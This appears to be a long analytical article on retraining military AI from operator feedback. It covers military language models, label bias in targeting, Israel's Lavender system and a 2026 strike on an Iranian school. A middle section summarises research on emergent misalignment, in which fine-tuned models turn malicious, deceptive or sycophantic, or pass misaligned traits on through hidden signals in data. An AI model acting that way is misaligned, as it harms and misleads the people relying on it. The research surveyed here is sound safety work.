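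The scores in the table rise steeply, but partly because the base model changed each time. A fairer comparison for TRACLM-v3 is Mistral's own question-answering version of the same base model, which scored 61 percent on the officer questions, nine points lower. TRACLM-v3 also beat that version by nine points on general knowledge, so its gain on the officer questions may come as much from better question-answer training as from doctrine. Llama 3, a civilian model of about the same size, scored 73 percent on the officer questions without any Army tuning by the team.

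The training on doctrine shows in how the model interprets military terms. When Ruiz and Sell asked about keeping an armoured brigade supplied with "Class III and Class V", TRACLM-v3 correctly explained these as fuel and ammunition. A civilian model built on the same base misidentified them as consumables and repair parts. Training TRACLM-v3 took 26 hours, or nearly 72 including the time to generate the questions. Ruiz and Sell mention DPO as an available technique, but they trained TRACLM on text and question-answer pairs.

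The second model, EdgeRunner 20B, is a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b that EdgeRunner AI trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third approved, repaired or discarded each pair. Military experts contributed mainly to the tests. A former Army cyber specialist wrote one test set, and three Army officers vetted the other three, which covered infantry work, combat medicine and general military knowledge.

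FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, a far larger model that runs in data centres. They used four test sets, each at three settings for reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven, which the company presents as parity. The ties are weak evidence because some of the test sets are small. On the 142 cyber questions, EdgeRunner 20B's error was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's at the medium setting, yet this counted as a tie. The company keeps the tests private, citing national security, but offers US military members and civil servants an audit.

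*Train the Trainers*, the 2026 mental-health proposal that updates its models only between deployments, comes closer to learning from users because its training data would include feedback from the soldiers who supervise the system. Its training test, however, used 500 largely synthetic conversations between psychiatrists and patients, 400 of them for training. The researchers trained an adapter of about 40 million weights, or 0.53 percent of the model, in just over eight minutes on one processor. The loss fell from about 1.9 to 0.90 on the training conversations and from 1.8 to about 1.2 on conversations held back for checking.

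Those figures show that an update of this size is quick and that the model learned something beyond its training examples, but not that it would assess a real soldier correctly or improve with feedback from the field.

### A simulation of people and AI learning together

Because few results exist on real military teams, some researchers simulate the loop. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model an operator and an advisory system that learn from each other. They track six quantities, including human expertise, trust and AI competence, and give each one a rate of change. For AI competence, A, the equation is:

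dA/dt = α₂F_AH − β₂σ_env

F_AH is the feedback that the human gives the AI, and σ_env is the uncertainty of the environment. The constants α₂ and β₂ set how strongly each affects competence. Competence rises when α₂F_AH exceeds β₂σ_env and falls when it is smaller. If uncertainty doubles, the team needs twice as much feedback to keep competence from falling.

The equation captures drift, the growing mismatch between training data and current conditions, but it leaves out a good deal. Positive feedback always increases competence in the equation, whereas a wrong label made the toy detector worse. Competence also changes continuously in the equation, but a system updated in batches would improve only when a new version arrived.

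Maathuis and Cools apply their model to a hypothetical cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The operator and the AI have an hour to assess proportionality by weighing the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage. The simulation starts with human expertise at 0.50, AI competence at 0.40 and uncertainty at 0.35. These values, and the weights that govern how much authority the AI receives, are assumptions and were not measured on a real team.

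For the first 30 minutes, both the human and the AI improve, and the balance between advantage and harm is slightly positive. Then, under the high uncertainty, trust collapses too fast for oversight to reduce the AI's authority gradually, so the authority drops abruptly and the balance turns negative. The balance is positive for only 44 percent of the hour, which in the scenario means delaying, replanning or cancelling the attack.

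This breakdown comes partly from how Maathuis and Cools built the model. They tied military advantage partly to the AI's authority, so withdrawing authority automatically lowers the advantage. They regard the model as effective because it reproduces expected behaviour, such as reducing autonomy under uncertainty, but they wrote that behaviour into the equations. The simulation can show how its assumptions interact, but it can't predict how a real headquarters would perform.

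### Forgetting

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older skills through new training, depends largely on how much the tuned model's answers to the new task differ from the original model's. The paper measures this difference by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ. In the language-model experiments, KL divergence accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning changed the models' answers less than supervised fine-tuning did, and therefore caused less forgetting for a similar gain on the new task.

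*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker correlation between forgetting and distance (0.52). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that one small model forgot more with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but learned the new task faster. An armed force that urgently needs to teach a model about a new enemy vehicle might accept more forgetting for faster learning, provided that someone checks what the model has lost.

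Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing general material into the new training set, a method called replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay with a small penalty on KL divergence. The combination cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning.

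EdgeRunner AI checked whether its military model had forgotten general skills, using six public tests of science, mathematics, instruction-following and similar abilities, each at three reasoning settings. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant decline, in school mathematics at the lowest setting. The developers had completed more than 40 full training runs and found that very small training steps worked best. A unit that fine-tunes a model only once, by following a recipe, may not do as well.

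### Unexpected changes in other behaviour

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects outside that training. When the change is harmful, it is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Training on bad advice can have the same effect. In experiments at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They used 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct answers had no such effect, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect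 than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples, which is closer to what a file of operators' corrections would contain. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice examples were subtly wrong, or when 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. An internal pattern that the researchers call a "toxic persona" became more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad, before the behaviour tests showed a problem.

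A language model wrote those errors on request, and honest human mistakes may be less dangerous. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such internal patterns to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses made from this content reliably caused misalignment, while fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. TRACLM-v3 and EdgeRunner 20B also learned from synthetic questions and answers, but theirs came from doctrine and passed quality checks. The finding is therefore a reason to test such data, but it is not evidence that either model is misaligned.

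Filtering may not catch everything. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that generated lists of numbers. Training another model on the lists could make that model misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Something similar might happen when one model writes another's military training questions, but this is an inference.

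Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models they trained on insecure code. Those two had more than 200 billion weights each, far more than TRACLM or EdgeRunner 20B. Asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, one of them wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

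But small models are not always safe. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect by training a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-weight model on similar financial data, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent. The training material seems to matter at least as much as model size.

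Stopping training early may prevent much of the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. The last safe copies kept 93 percent of the task performance on average, though one kept only 75 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the learning schedule but found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible because a model stopped early has usually not reached the lowest loss. They suggest that developers may have to give up some fit to the training examples.

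Mixing in general data, the remedy for forgetting, also helps against emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five safeguards. The best overall was mixing in general examples chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model rated them.

Repairing a model after a bad update is less certain. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1 percent by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery in their smaller model, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. Restoring the earlier version is therefore a safer response to a bad update than further training.

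A single misalignment score can also hide what has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with similar overall scores could behave very differently. This matters for an advisory system because a staff would probably notice abuse at once but might take a long time to notice flattery.

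None of these experiments used a military model, and there appears to be no published test of one for emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's example of a defence ministry whose fine-tuned model turns deceptive is hypothetical. The nearest evidence is that EdgeRunner 20B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly after military training, whereas GPT-4o did markedly worse on that test after training on insecure code. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) also found that EdgeRunner 20B answered 3.0 percent of a set of sensitive military questions, the same share as before the training. Both results are mildly reassuring about training on vetted doctrine, but neither covers training on operators' corrections, some of which will be wrong.

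## Missing, one-sided and outdated evidence

In wartime it is unusually hard to find out which of the operators' corrections are wrong. Developers may have a reliable answer for only a few of a system's outputs, and those few can differ systematically from the rest. An answer that was once right may also have gone out of date.

### Why war seldom supplies ground truth

When a detector marks an object as a launcher and aircraft bomb it, the explosion destroys much of the evidence of what it was, and the wreck usually lies in territory that friendly inspectors cannot enter. If an analyst rejects the detection, the aircraft go elsewhere and nobody learns whether the rejection was a mistake.

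The main substitute for an inspection is battle damage assessment. Under US doctrine, analysts consider physical damage, loss of function and the effect on the wider enemy system. A satellite image can show a hole in a roof but seldom what was under it, so an assessor may report a destroyed target when the building never held anything military. A label taken from that report would record that the weapon hit its aim point, but the detector needs to learn whether the object was a launcher.

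In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. But the *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993) found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, as opposed to decoys, trucks and other objects that resembled launchers. All 80 reports might therefore have been wrong, and a detector trained on them could have learned to identify decoys and trucks as launchers.

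Labels can also change later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed 10 civilians because of a misidentification. The Pentagon defended the strike for 19 days before it admitted the mistake. In a training set assembled during those days, the strike would have been labeled a correct identification.

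### Checking only the best leads

Most of the evidence that does arrive concerns leads that somebody already believed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

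Suppose a detector flags 1,000 objects as launchers. The unit has enough drones to check only 100 objects, so it sensibly sends them to the 100 with the highest scores. The crews confirm that 90 of these are launchers. Another 360 launchers are among the 900 unchecked objects, but no one knows this.

| Group | Flagged | Real launchers | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
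| All others | 900 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 100 | 90 |

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real. The unit measures 90/100, or 90 percent, but the true figure is 450/1,000, or 45 percent. The drone crews made no mistake, but they looked at the objects the detector was surest about, which were not typical of the list.

From the drone flights alone, the developers can conclude only that between 90 and 990 of the 1,000 objects are launchers. If they leave the unchecked objects out of the next training run, 90 percent of the detector's training examples are launchers. If they treat "not confirmed" as "not a launcher", the share labeled as launchers falls to 9 percent, and the detector trains on 360 real launchers labeled 0.

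A random sample of the unchecked objects would help a great deal. If the drones visit 50 of the 900 at random, they should find about 20 launchers, or 40 percent. The estimated total is then 90 + 0.4 × 900 = 450 launchers. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but the 95 percent confidence interval for precision, about 33 to 57 percent, is narrow enough to rule out 90 percent. In training, each of the 50 objects should count 18 times, because it represents 18 of the 900.

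The sample requires 50 flights to objects that the system ranks low, while the commander wants every drone over the ones most likely to be launchers. The sample also excludes launchers that the detector never flagged. To find those, drones would have to photograph random patches of ground as well.

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest a method that needs fewer resources and uses the differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases more people and so produces more labels, which researchers can use to test how a stricter rule would have done. A unit could do the same with an analyst who passes on many leads for checking. The method works only if cases reach the decision-makers more or less at random. That might be roughly true of analysts on different shifts, but not of analysts who each cover their own region.

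### Learning from known positives only

An intelligence service may have a list of several hundred known members of an armed group but not know for certain whether anyone else belongs to the group. People not on the list are unlabelled rather than confirmed as non-members. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how a model can still learn from such a list.

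Let x stand for the features of a person or object. Let y = 1 if the person really is a member, or the object really is a launcher, and let s = 1 if somebody has confirmed it. Nobody confirms a false case, so s can be 1 only when y is 1. If every real case has the same chance c of confirmation, then

p(s=1|x) = p(y=1|x) × c

and therefore

p(y=1|x) = p(s=1|x)/c

In practice, developers train an ordinary classifier to tell confirmed cases from everything else, and then divide its score by c.

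If the 90 confirmed launchers in the earlier example are instead a random fifth of all 450, then c = 0.2. Among 200 objects that look alike, patrols have confirmed 24 as launchers, and the classifier gives each object a score of 24/200 = 0.12. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.6, so about 120 of the 200 should be launchers. With a threshold of 0.6, a system using the uncorrected score would have hidden all of them.

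The correction assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. The drone flights break that assumption because the crews confirmed every launcher among the top 100 and none of the other 360 launchers. The developers don't know the total, so they have to estimate c. One of Elkan and Noto's methods uses the average score that the classifier gives to confirmed cases held back from training, which works if the features separate real cases cleanly from false ones. Here that average is 0.9, so the corrected scores are 0.9/0.9 = 1 for the top 100 and 0/0.9 = 0 for everything else. The developers would conclude that there are 100 launchers, when there are actually 450.

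Elkan and Noto tested their method on a protein database, looking for transport proteins that a specialist collection had missed. Unlike proteins, members of an armed group try to avoid being found, so the ones a service already knows are likely to be prominent or careless, or to use telephones more than the others.

### Israel's rankings of people

The fullest public description of a military system of this kind comes from an Israeli officer. *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (The Guardian, 2024) reported a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He said that when the unit knew some members of a group, it could use software to find the rest. The software worked out the known members' close circles, calculated features, ranked the results and applied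 a threshold. The unit had used the tool in the Gaza fighting of May 2021. Intelligence officers then gave feedback that improved the algorithm, and the colonel stressed that people made the decisions.

His description fits learning from known positives, with a feedback loop added. Two problems could follow, though both are inferences because the reported talk gave no figures on mistaken labels. First, officers probably review only people who score above the threshold, so their feedback has the same gap as the drone flights. Second, the people they confirm can join the known members used to start the next ranking. If the service first found members through their phone calls, the software will look for people with similar calls, officers will confirm some of them, and the list will lean further towards people who use phones. A member who sends messages by courier may never score high enough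 for an officer to examine.

The reports on Lavender, Israel's system for marking people as suspected militants, suggest that labels can also depend on where a threshold is set. *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. One officer added that the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative.

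Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data reportedly included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry. A rescue worker and a fighter may both make calls at night, move about during attacks and talk to officials. If both are labelled as operatives, the model will learn to give high scores to other, previously unsuspected rescue workers. A checker who uses the same loose definition will count these results as correct. For example, if 90 of 100 marked people meet the loose definition but 20 of the 90 are rescue workers, precision is 90 percent by that definition and 70 percent by a stricter one that excludes rescue workers.

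Israel's army rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It describes Habsora, the system for buildings and other sites, as a tool that suggests which physical objects an analyst should research. The army says that an analyst must examine each of Habsora's suggestions independently and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. It also says that neither tool selects targets or may be the sole basis for identifying one.

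Despite the denial, the army's description is compatible with ranking, because a database can hold scores. The statement does not mention the 37,000 names, the definition of an operative in the training data or any error rate. The army says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, but gives no details of the verification. It also says the tools build on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, so if those analysts miscategorised someone, the tools start from that mistake.

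Outsiders can't verify either version. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the army is defending itself against accusations of unlawful killing. It is also only an inference that Lavender is the tool the colonel described, or a successor to it.

### What "90 percent" could mean

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found 90 percent correct. Random sampling avoids the mistake made with the drones, but the staff can hardly have had ground truth about several hundred people in Gaza. They presumably compared Lavender's selections with other intelligence, so the figure would measure agreement with that intelligence.

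The calculations below are illustrations, because nobody has published the numbers needed for real ones. The 90 percent figure comes from a check on people the system had selected, so it is most naturally read as precision, the share of those selected who were operatives. If so, 33,300 of the 37,000 were operatives and 3,700 were not.

People often use "90 percent accurate" to mean something else, namely that a system recognises 90 percent of members (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of non-members (its specificity). Suppose that 2 percent of a population of one million are members. The system marks 18,000 of the 20,000 members. It also marks 98,000 of the 980,000 non-members, so precision is

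18,000 / (18,000 + 98,000) ≈ 0.16

Only about 16 percent of the marked people would be members, because there are 49 non-members for every member. For 90 percent of the marked people to be members, the system would have to clear 99.8 percent of non-members while keeping the same sensitivity.

The reported list of up to 37,000 names is too short to have come from a system with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity screening all of Gaza. At a base rate of 2 percent, such a system would mark about 267,000 of the territory's 2.3 million people, seven times the reported maximum. To produce 37,000 names at the same base rate, it would have to screen only about 320,000 people. The calculation is therefore a warning about a common misreading, not an estimate of Lavender's errors.

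A moving threshold is a more practical worry. Suppose the staff drew their sample from a list of 20,000 people, found that 90 percent were operatives, and the army then lowered the bar until the list reached 37,000. If 40 percent of the 17,000 additional people were operatives, the full list would contain 18,000 + 6,800 = 24,800 operatives, and precision would fall to 67 percent. The 90 percent figure would still be true of the original list. Abraham does not report that this happened, but his source's remark about the bar shows why a precision figure means little without its threshold.

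### Sensors that return to the same place

The software can affect where people collect data, as well as which leads they check. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied the effect on data collection in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, but their work applies to armed forces only by analogy.

They model a police force with an urn of balls, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, and a patrol goes to the matching district. The software then puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol discovered a crime.

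Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and patrols discover a crime on 60 percent of their visits to A and 30 percent of their visits to B. A has twice as much crime, so it would get two thirds of the patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. But A gains balls faster, so it gets more patrols, which add still more balls. By the time A has 1,000 balls, B has only about 100, and A gets 91 percent of the patrols. In the long run A's share approaches 100 percent, even though B's crime rate never changes.

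Even equal crime rates don't guarantee an equal split of patrols. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, luck in the first few draws has a lasting effect, and A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Half the time, one of two identical districts ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

The same thing could happen in an armed force, with drones in place of patrols and detected launchers in place of crimes. Drones find launchers in one valley, the software predicts more there, and the next drones go to the same valley. The neighbouring valley looks quiet because nobody is watching it. Retraining makes the problem worse, since nearly all the new images show the first valley's terrain.

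The comparison has limits. Launcher crews move when they notice drones, which may break the loop. Armed forces also get information that doesn't depend on the software's predictions, such as from satellites on fixed orbits and troops under fire. Ensign and colleagues considered a similar source, crimes reported by residents, and found that these reports weaken the runaway loop but don't remove it. No public source appears to document such a loop in a military system.

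Their remedy is to give less weight to discoveries from places that patrols visit often. After each discovery, the software draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. When A holds two thirds of the balls, it gains a ball on 2/3 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 13.3 percent of days, and B gains one on 1/3 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 6.7 percent. A gains balls twice as fast as B, so its share stays at two thirds, which matches its share of crime. A drone unit could discount detections from heavily watched areas in the same way. It would still need to send some flights to neglected areas, because adjusting the weight of detections cannot reveal launchers that no sensor has seen.

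### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times article, apparently a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In mid-October 2026, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public knowledge of the cause comes mainly from unnamed officials and satellite images.

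These accounts largely agree that the target data was out of date. Two sources told Reuters so in March (The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relays a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command, which ran the attack, created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

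Officials told the Los Angeles Times that an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Planners were still using the old classification seven years later. In an advisory system's feedback loop, the equivalent failure would be that new information is recorded but does not lead to an update.

Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also showed alerts calling for officers to re-verify old records, and that commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays this account and adds that much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense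 for finding launchers, which can move within the hour, but the use of a building can change completely even though its location doesn't.

Even if only 2 percent of the records on fixed sites became wrong each year, about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would be wrong after ten years without a check, or about 180 in a list of 1,000. The 2 percent is an assumption, and the real rate for Iran is unknown. Planners could not have estimated it from the records that analysts had refreshed, because those mostly concerned a different kind of target.

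Some details still conflict. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, already showed the fence and the playground, so the officials may have used a poorer or older picture than the report implies. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The mission said the US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, an outdated building record was not the only evidence behind the strike. The mission also faulted the US for failing to update its intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective.

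Outdated records can do further damage if developers use them as training labels. A model trained to match satellite images with database entries would have been given images of a soccer pitch and painted walls labeled "Revolutionary Guard facility", and might have learned to treat both as signs of such a facility. Nothing published suggests that this happened with Minab.

### AI's part in the strike

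Officials involved in the investigation say the school, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven Smart System with other potential targets and was then among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said more generally that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran. It is not publicly known whether a model ranked the school or staff chose it with Maven's ordinary filters and lists.

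The role of language models is just as unclear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in the selection. Neither account establishes whether Claude processed any information about this site.

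Image analysis might have caught the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that human reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. The check depended on a reviewer first suspecting an error, and reviewers who saw only the outdated material had little reason to suspect one.

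Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This is an example of users trusting a system too much. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in that position, though two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. If so, at least part of what the staff had expected was technically possible.

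Semafor's sources blame people for the strike, while Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify failures it did not create. The two views are compatible. The wrong classification predated the war by years, so the planning software probably did not create it, but faster list-making left less time to find the error. At the same time, Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

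No published account claims that Maven had learned the classification from its users' feedback or that any model had been retrained on it. The unreleased report may show whether the 2019 note, the warning about the record's age or a recent image of the playground ever appeared on a planner's screen.

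## Human bias and incentives in feedback

An analyst can have enough evidence to judge an output and still record the wrong answer. Some people trust a machine too much and others too little, and people in a hierarchy notice what their superiors want to hear. Armed forces can also reward one kind of record over another, as Ukraine does by giving drone units points for filmed strikes.

### Accepted advice as a label

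Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Suppose a detector marks 1,000 objects as launchers, and 800 of them really are. The analysts never reject a real launcher, but they catch only 50 of the 200 errors.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Other objects | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

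Analysts accepted 95 percent of the detections, so a developer who counts every accepted detection as correct will think the detector is right 95 percent of the time. It is actually right 80 percent of the time, and 150 of the 950 accepted objects (about 16 percent) are not launchers.

Training on this log makes the detector worse. If the detector cannot tell the 1,000 objects apart, its score for them settles at the share labelled as launchers, which is 0.95 when it should be 0.8. The next analyst sees a higher score beside the same kind of fuel truck and may check it less carefully.

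Developers could expose the problem by having someone with more time or better evidence re-examine a random sample of accepted items. At five minutes each, 100 items would take a little over eight hours. The auditor should find about 16 mistakes, which would put the error rate between 9 and 23 percent. Developers could then label every unaudited acceptance 0.84 instead of 1, and the detector's score would return to about 0.8, but they still wouldn't know which acceptances were wrong. An auditor who sees the same blurred frame with the word "launcher" still on it will also probably repeat the analyst's mistake.

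### How often people follow wrong advice

The catch rate of one quarter is an assumption. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured something close to a catch rate in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, and had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own answer.

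People who knew least about AI switched their answers after 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people rely on it about as much as they should. The evidence for the last group is thin because only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since half of the advice was right.

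The earlier respondents were civilians. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, and after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

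The civilians had more reason to take advice, because in practice rounds they identified 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 77 percent for the cadets and 50 percent for guessing. The gap in advice-taking remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. It might come from military training, the kind of student West Point admits, or the three years between the two surveys, and the researchers accept that they cannot prove that training caused it.

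Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of trials, about as often as civilians. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine more than its record deserves. The figure is probably too high. It should cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, and they count 516 of these. But 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, would produce only about 519 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The 44.4 percent therefore seems to include many cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

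The experiment depends on recording people's own judgement before they see the advice, which would also improve military feedback. An analyst who called an object a launcher before seeing the detector's label provides better evidence than one who changed their mind to match it. Recording first answers for a random tenth of a shift's 300 detections would take five minutes, at ten seconds each. The software would have to mark each detection's place on the image but hide its class and score until the analyst had answered. This wouldn't reveal launchers that the detector missed, a kind of error that Kahn and colleagues could not measure either.

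### When soldiers distrust the machine

A larger study of military personnel found aversion to AI rather than over-reliance on it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many bystanders might be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

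Comparing people's trust in a machine with their trust in a human adviser shows which they trust more, but they may trust both too much. Suppose officers approve 70 percent of the bad strikes that a colleague proposes and 60 percent of the bad strikes that a machine proposes. They would count as averse to algorithms, but their approvals would still make very poor training labels, because 60 percent of the machine's bad strikes would be labeled as acceptable.

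*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that labels like those of a vision model made no statistically significant difference, in either direction, to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In the 2024 test, 81 Australian trainee officers each watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds as the gunner of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and others had none.

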